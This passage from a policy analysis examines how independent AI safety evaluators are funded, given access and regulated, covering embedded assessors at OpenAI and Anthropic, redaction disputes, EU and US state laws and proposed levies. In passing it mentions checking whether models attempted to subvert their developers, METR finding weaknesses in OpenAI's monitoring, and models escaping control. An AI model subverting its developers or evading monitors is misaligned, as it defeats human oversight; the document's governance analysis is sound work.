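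| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI's general policy is to offer pay | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Confidential information | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Confidential information | Public findings after redaction | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
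| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee. OpenAI covers computing | A few models, raw reasoning and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI executives, then a board safety committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

Three of the five arrangements involve no fee, but in all five the developer controls access and can remove information from the report. Working inside a company also makes evaluators somewhat more dependent on it. Anthropic wants operationally independent evaluators, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. The team would struggle to continue if Anthropic withdrew them.

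OpenAI must approve the people whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for anyone handling secret models, but they also let the company turn away a well-known critic. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops assessors from taking a job at a company right after assessing it, because the prospect of such a job might make them want to impress the company.

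The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that the company never planned to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete, unredacted findings. The committee can question OpenAI's managers, but outsiders would have to trust it to act.

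Apollo Research has a different restriction. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the system's logs, to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes an employee's warning harder to use when the company holds all the written evidence.

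Assessors may find it hard to reach employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

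### Redaction at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to be the most independent of the five. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The first major report, however, shows how much influence a developer can have without a veto.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions so that confidential details wouldn't speed up other companies' work on AI. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

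Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how it speeds up research could help competitors move faster too, which might make everyone less safe. But those details are also commercially valuable, and readers who can't see them can't judge whether safety or commercial interest explains a particular redaction. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion, but the public has only METR's judgment. In the inequality, redaction lowers q because nobody outside can check whether the evaluator was too lenient or too harsh.

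### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI ran into trouble within three weeks of its announcement. OpenAI had said Apollo would get selected models and snapshots, relevant training data, monitoring records, access to researchers and the computing it needed. These were to help Apollo assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

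In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give, as quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen also said the company was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

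The two companies may partly be describing different stages, since Chen referred to *initial* access and the talks had not finished. But if Apollo only ever saw one part of one model's training, it could hardly judge whether any of OpenAI's models had attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had also said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

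Apollo's complaint is some evidence that evaluators don't always protect their relationships with developers. Apollo normally charges developers for its work, yet it publicly criticised a major developer while still negotiating. This was easier because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions. Chen's reaction suggests that speaking out still has a downside.

### The critics' case

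Some critics think these arrangements benefit developers more than the public. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, and Gyges finds the comparison with banking so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

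Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's team began the work announced in October. METR's later report doesn't address the point about authority, but it does answer part of the criticism, because a captive evaluator would have had little reason to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

Outside assessors can also help a company argue against regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. Even if an evaluator does careful work and publishes every limitation, a company could still use its presence as a reason to leave oversight to the industry.

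A clean report should be more reassuring when the test was more likely to find a problem. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If deep access would give evaluators a 90 percent chance of finding it, a clean result cuts the chance of a flaw to about 2 percent. If narrow access would give them a 30 percent chance, a clean result cuts it only to 15 percent. In both cases the developer can announce that independent experts found nothing, and few customers will read far enough to learn how much access the experts had.

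Critics have a deeper worry about who bears the burden of proof. The maker of a new medicine must show that it works and is acceptably safe before selling it, but an AI developer can usually release a model unless someone gives it a good reason not to. Evaluators, journalists and the people at risk have to find that reason, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. If evaluators run out of time or access and remain uncertain, the developer can release the model anyway.

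Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and was later one of three safety employees the company fired. According to NPR, he wrote on X that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

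### How evaluators can answer

Evaluators have a lot to lose if they are caught softening their findings. Donors have no reason to fund METR if they think it flatters developers, and an Apollo report would be worth little to a customer who expected it to be favourable whatever the facts. But the history of credit ratings is a warning against relying on reputation alone, and reputation is a weak safeguard where softening is hard to detect. If nobody else can test the model or see the evidence, a softened finding may never come to light.

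Disclosure makes it easier to judge the conditions an evaluator works under. Transluce will document its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. It will also report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If an evaluator reports that it asked for five sets of records and got two, readers can give a clean result less weight. Readers would not have had this information under the OpenAI contract that made its own terms confidential.

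A common standard also makes evaluators easier to compare and helps them negotiate. An evaluator can tell a developer that its conditions are the usual ones, and a developer that refuses has to explain why its case is different. Developers can still refuse, though, and evaluators that need the work may accept weaker conditions. The disclosures also help only if people read them, and a headline is likely to report the conclusion without the list of refused requests.

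Apollo's principles call for evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which moves some of the burden of proof back to the developer. If OpenAI claims that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo can't get the records to check, Apollo should conclude that OpenAI has not supported its claim. Under the usual arrangement, the same lack of records would lead to a report of no problems. The difference matters only if somebody treats an unsupported claim as a reason to wait.

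Evaluators can also point to findings that developers would probably have preferred to avoid. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new weaknesses when it stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had read the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

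Anthropic's statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have learned something different from the other wording. Only an evaluator with access to the private report could point this out. This is the strongest argument for accepting some dependence on developers, because an evaluator that stayed outside to preserve its independence would not have seen the number.

These cases show that evaluators sometimes criticise the companies that give them access, and that the companies sometimes allow it. They can't show how often evaluators hold back, because the public wouldn't see a finding that a developer suppressed or that an evaluator decided not to pursue. A frank report also doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. METR can tell the public that Anthropic removed evidence, but it can't make Anthropic restore it, and Anthropic decides whether METR's team can stay.

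## What do laws and public pledges require developers to pay for?

A developer that sells a frontier model in the European Union must evaluate it for severe risks. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have usually promised to let outsiders evaluate their models too. American states mostly require developers to publish what they do about such risks. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

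| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must arrange | Who picks the outsider | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Its own evaluations, plus outside ones if it signed the Code | Developer | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Its own risk assessments | Outside testing is optional | $1 million |
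| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Its own risk assessments | Outside testing is optional | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits January 2028 | A yearly outside audit | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor, hired by 31 December | Developer | None |

### The European rules

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must evaluate these models, attack them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers who breach them.

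The Act lets a developer do all of this testing itself. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply, and those that do also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If they found none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk, but they save the cost of the test, so they have little reason to help train more evaluators.

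Signatories of the Code also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. Elsewhere, developers grant free access at their own discretion and can withdraw it. The Code makes it part of the cost of selling in Europe, though somebody else may still have to pay the evaluators' wages. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

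The Code asks for "appropriate" access, information and time for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they match to the Code's own wording:

- At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
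- The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information about it, and suits a significant jump in ability.
- The highest gives evaluators full access, including the ability to train the model further.

Each step requires the developer to spend more on staff time and security. Evaluators also need enough time. In 2025, Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If regulators accept the lowest level for every release, a developer could keep its promise with a short, cheap test.

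### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of any outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act instead has developers report directly to regulators. Californians therefore see more of this information.

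New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March that bring it into line with California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write further rules, so the requirements may become stricter without a new vote. Large developers will also pay a share of the regulator's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains.

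Both states considered compulsory audits, but neither final law requires them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required an audit every year from 2030, a date chosen to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. Bommasani and colleagues write that New York lawmakers were also considering annual audits in 2025.

The laws cover only catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model's escape from control. The laws therefore don't require developers to test for bias or measure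 a model's electricity use.

Developers write their own frameworks, and the states can penalise them for not complying. This makes a promise to use outside testers more credible, because breaking it can now lead to a fine. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. It is much harder to show that a developer has broken a commitment to outside testing "where appropriate" than a commitment to three weeks of it.

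For the earlier example of a company with $10 billion in annual sales, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals the sales lost in about nine hours of delay. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor each year, beginning in January 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with its duties to publish a framework, follow it, report on its models and make no misleading claims about risk. The auditor does not have to test a model, so a developer could pass without any outsider having measured what its newest model can do.

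The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids the developer from tying the payment to the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers an evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits or has staff who own the developer's shares.

Auditors must get whatever material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of getting the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the Act, the state's emergency agency and attorney general get only the redacted version, although the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can.

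A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

Developers helped shape these terms. The X Radio reports that lawmakers clarified what qualifications auditors need, what an audit must contain and how company secrets are protected after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

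The Act also protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a danger or a breach to the state. Their reports could expose problems that an auditor misses, at almost no cost. The protection doesn't cover outside evaluators, for whom Bommasani and colleagues had recommended legal safe harbours in California.

Two other states have started to regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, while the other creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Virginia has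 asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

### Voluntary schemes from the White House

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, which the administration cut to 30 days after industry objected. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for the earlier version, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). For the company in the earlier example, a 90-day delay would cost about $250 million in sales and a 30-day delay about $80 million, or less if the review overlapped with other work.

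In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their safety staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

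The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company can meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract by 31 December.

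Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't define who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without rules on qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might, for example, help design a company's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain business from the stricter qualifications she recommends. Her criticism is still reasonable, because Illinois lawmakers addressed the same matters in law.

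The accord may also add little testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have agreements with embedded assessors. It could make more difference at a signatory without such an agreement.

A company could make its pledge enforceable by writing it into the safety framework that California requires it to follow. The state could then fine the company for breaking the pledge, and that risk gives a cautious company a good reason to leave the pledge out.

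### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023, fifteen companies voluntarily pledged to the Biden administration that, among other things, they would have both insiders and outsiders test the security of their systems before release. Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting the files that contain a trained model. A company that kept its promise without telling anyone would also have scored badly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies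 broke them.

New York's legislature similarly found, in its law, that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all were providing consistent and sufficient information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

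Companies can also do only the minimum a pledge requires. A promise of outside testing doesn't set how long the test must last, and a promise of "employee-like" access leaves room for disputes such as the one between Apollo and OpenAI. OpenAI had scored best of the companies on its 2023 commitments. Yet Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

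### How a mandate changes the incentives

A law that applies to every developer can stop careful ones from losing sales to rivals that test less. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and four weeks of testing would cost each one $10 million but save it $20 million by catching flaws. If only one tests, it also loses $40 million in sales to the other.

| Invented case | Net gain of developer A | Net gain of developer B |
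|---|---|---|
| Both test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only A tests | −$30 million | $40 million |
| Neither tests | $0 | $0 |

Whatever B does, A earns $30 million more by not testing, and vice versa, so without a rule neither tests. If a law makes both test, each is $10 million better off, before counting any benefit to the public. This gives developers a selfish reason to want regulation, as long as it applies to their rivals. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

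In this example, a fine changes the decision only if the developer expects to pay more than $30 million for not testing. The American states' maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million are far too low, while the EU's could be high enough for a large company. Bad publicity would add to the deterrent, and a state could find more than one violation. But the state laws don't require four weeks of testing. They let each company decide how long to test and make every large developer publish its results, which removes part of the advantage of staying silent.

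A mandate also makes many companies need auditors at the same time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few auditors will qualify at first. Prices rise when companies must buy audits and few auditors can provide them. Illinois gave the market almost 18 months to prepare, while the White House accord gave its signatories three months.

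The fine limits how far the price can rise. A developer that cared only about money would not pay much more than $1 million for its first Illinois audit, since it could skip the audit and pay the fine instead. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more. A shortage could therefore push the price of a thorough audit above what such a developer would pay.

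The ban on paying for results doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories could before the experiment there. Suppose one auditor charges $1 million and has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious breach, and another charges $400,000 and has a 20 percent chance. If both meet the law's standard of competence, the developer saves $600,000 by hiring the second and is less likely to have to publish an embarrassing report.

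### Compliance costs and small developers

The audit is the easiest cost to estimate. If it cost $1 million, it would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. For a start-up with sales of $5 million, it would take 20 percent. Desai warns that audits too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, and the objection that fixed costs favour large developers would be strong if the law also applied to companies below the threshold.

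Illinois's requirements for frontier developers depend largely on revenue. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework or an auditor. Staying below the threshold saves too little to make a company hold back its growth, because $1 million is small compared with what another few million dollars in annual sales could be worth. A company that crosses the threshold after the rule takes effect has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

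Large developers have other costs, including staff time to prepare for the auditor and state fees. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its Act among them, so they will help fund a public body that they can't choose or dismiss. The Act doesn't provide for the state to use this money to test models.

Overlapping laws could multiply these costs. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed California's auditing laws because it feared that separate state rules would fragment the market. So far the states have mostly avoided this. Latham & Watkins found that California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, so a company that complies with the first two will need only modest changes before the Illinois audits begin. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law that requires outside audits. Congress has not passed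 such a law, and states have continued to legislate despite its attempts to override their AI rules.

Revenue thresholds are a weak safety measure because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models, sell very little and not need an audit under Illinois law. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be able to change what is measured as well as the number. The EU sets no minimum revenue, but its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a laboratory that kept its model for internal use could avoid them.

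## How else could testing be funded?

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and even the evaluators that refuse fees rely on them for free model use or access. The alternatives give some of this power to a common fund, a government, an insurer or a licensed private body. Four criteria help to compare them:

- The evaluator's income should not depend on the company it tests.
- There should be enough money for staff and slow tests as well as model use.
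- Payment should rise with risk, so that the makers of more dangerous models pay more and those models get more testing.
- The evaluator should have a reason to find flaws.

Changing who pays the evaluator does little to reduce the cost of delay, because the developer still loses sales during testing. In the earlier invented example, each week of testing cost the developer $5 million. If $200,000 of that was the evaluator's fee and someone else paid it, the best test length for the developer would increase by only about half a day. New funding will therefore make tests more independent, but it won't make them much longer unless developers also have to wait for the results.

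### A voluntary industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier developers each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. The leading companies, which spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period.

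Koivula and Tlaie base their proposal on the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a system that now covers products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to found a similar association before their first disaster.

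But the boiler owners had a stronger motive to find faults. An explosion would wreck the owner's building, and an association that insured boilers lost money when it missed a fault. The AI fund would pay no claims, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the industry. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that insurance is harder for AI because the risks are global, and they also want strong liability laws.

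A voluntary fund also has the free-rider problem that keeps banks from sharing the cost of a test. A developer that stays out saves up to $50 million and still benefits if the fund makes customers trust AI more. A member could also leave after a harsh report. Meta dealt with part of this problem when it set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that also holds the board members' contracts. It can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more. An AI fund built the same way would be independent until it needed new money.

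### A compulsory levy

A law could make every frontier developer help pay for testing. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026. A levy of 0.1 percent on that revenue would raise about $100 million a year.

This is ten times what the American government's institute gets, and somewhat more than the British institute's budget, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million. METR's record $71 million in commitments may have to last several years. At AVERI's cost per head, the levy would pay for about 215 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that organisations dedicated to safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people. If that means 300, the levy could enlarge the field by about 70 percent, provided these organisations could hire enough people.

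The levy would also cover large bills that evaluators now ask developers to pay. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The levy could fund 250 such investigations a year, or five $5 million audits with $75 million left over.

Developers could easily afford it. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would pay $10 million. If its next model would raise those sales by a tenth, delaying the release by four days would reduce sales by about the same amount. If the company passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise by 2 cents.

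Making the levy rise with risk is harder. Like the Illinois audit rule, a levy on revenue would miss a company that builds a dangerous model but sells nothing. Koivula and Tlaie's formula would charge that company $10 million if it had $20 billion in capital spending. But capital spending is also an imperfect measure of risk, since a company might spend heavily on data centres that serve an older, safer model.

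*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) suggests basing fees on the expected work, including how complex the assessment is, how much access it needs and how much the model has changed. Such fees follow risk more closely, but a developer could reduce its fee by describing a major change as a minor update, so somebody else should judge how much the model has changed.

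Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they profit from the products that create the risk. They cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that people doing something risky know more about its dangers than outsiders, but may invest too little in understanding or reducing them. Some of the paper's authors work for AI evaluation organisations that could gain from such a fund.

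### Two American precedents

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and let it charge a compulsory "accounting support fee". *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the fee will raise $306 million in 2026. Public companies will pay $280.3 million of this, and brokers and dealers the other $25.7 million.

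A levy has supported the PCAOB, a large specialist body, for more than two decades. Thomson Reuters reports that the board expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026. But a levy doesn't protect an overseer from politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves the board's budget, and it cut the 2026 fee by 18.4 percent from the year before. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" and calling his agency's supervision a crucial check on the board's power. An AI levy would need a similar check on waste, but a government could use that check to weaken an evaluator it disliked.

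The budget figures don't show whether audits improved. The levy pays for somebody to check accounting firms' work, but public companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them, so one conflict of interest remains. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would raise the chance, in the earlier inequality, that outsiders catch a softened finding, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the developer.

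Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund part of the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The companies run their own clinical trials, but the agency's staff review the results and decide whether to approve the drug. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency.

The fees came with target times for decisions, and reviews became faster in the years that followed. This is good evidence that industry money can increase a regulator's capacity, but weaker evidence that it improves safety, since a regulator with deadlines may have less time for doubtful cases. AI developers would probably also want quick decisions in return for a levy.

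The drug fee pays for a review of the company's evidence, and the accounting fee pays for supervision of the company's auditor. Neither pays for an independent test of the product, so an AI levy that paid outside evaluators to run their own tests would go further than both.

### Evaluators that the developer doesn't choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator select and assign the evaluators of AI models, and pay them from a compulsory fund. A similar system made Gujarat's auditors more truthful.

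Evaluators would compete for each assignment by submitting a plan. A committee would first reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work among them. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would make little sense if only one of them understood biological weapons. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement.

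The administrator would pay the evaluator as each agreed stage of the work was completed, but wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward a lenient report or punish a critical one. A separate body would review the quality of the work. Some of the money would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents.

These repeated tests matter because an evaluator with a guaranteed fee may be tempted to do too little. If careless work saves it $300,000 and losing its licence would cost it $5 million, it has a financial reason to be careful only if the chance of getting caught is above 6 percent. If rechecks always detected careless work, a fund could meet this condition by rechecking one report in ten, but not one in twenty.

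Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each failure might report trivial ones and neglect evidence that a model was safe. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy avoided this problem, but accuracy is harder to judge when experts disagree about whether a model schemed or made a mistake.

A central fund could also pay for tests that developers and donors neglect. Kalkar and colleagues want it to cover ordinary uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. In their example of a school tutor built on a frontier model, the fund would pick an evaluator that understood education, and teachers and parents would get findings they could use.

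Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has a simpler way to make firms pay for reviews without letting them choose the reviewer. It can require a review by an independent "skilled person" and can appoint that person itself, at the firm's expense. An AI regulator with this power wouldn't need a fund. It could order a review after an incident or a suspicious test result, so spending would rise with risk.

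### A standards body financed by industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would test frontier models with government agencies and national laboratories. It would be patterned on FINRA, a self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract top experts and run tests on a large scale. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

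Claims Journal (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised the plan. It also reported that the White House was considering a similar regulator, though it was unclear how it would be funded. In September, the White House instead agreed to an accord under which each company hires its own auditor.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) think a body like FINRA could work but worry about industry influence. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the public members' interests can change over time. They therefore propose that no industry money should fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations.

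They would also put funding and model access in the same multi-year agreement, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models the developer uses only internally. An evaluator with a secure income but without that access could not have examined the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Taxes

Taxes are a natural way to fund a public good, and a tax-funded evaluator doesn't need fees from developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government might test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

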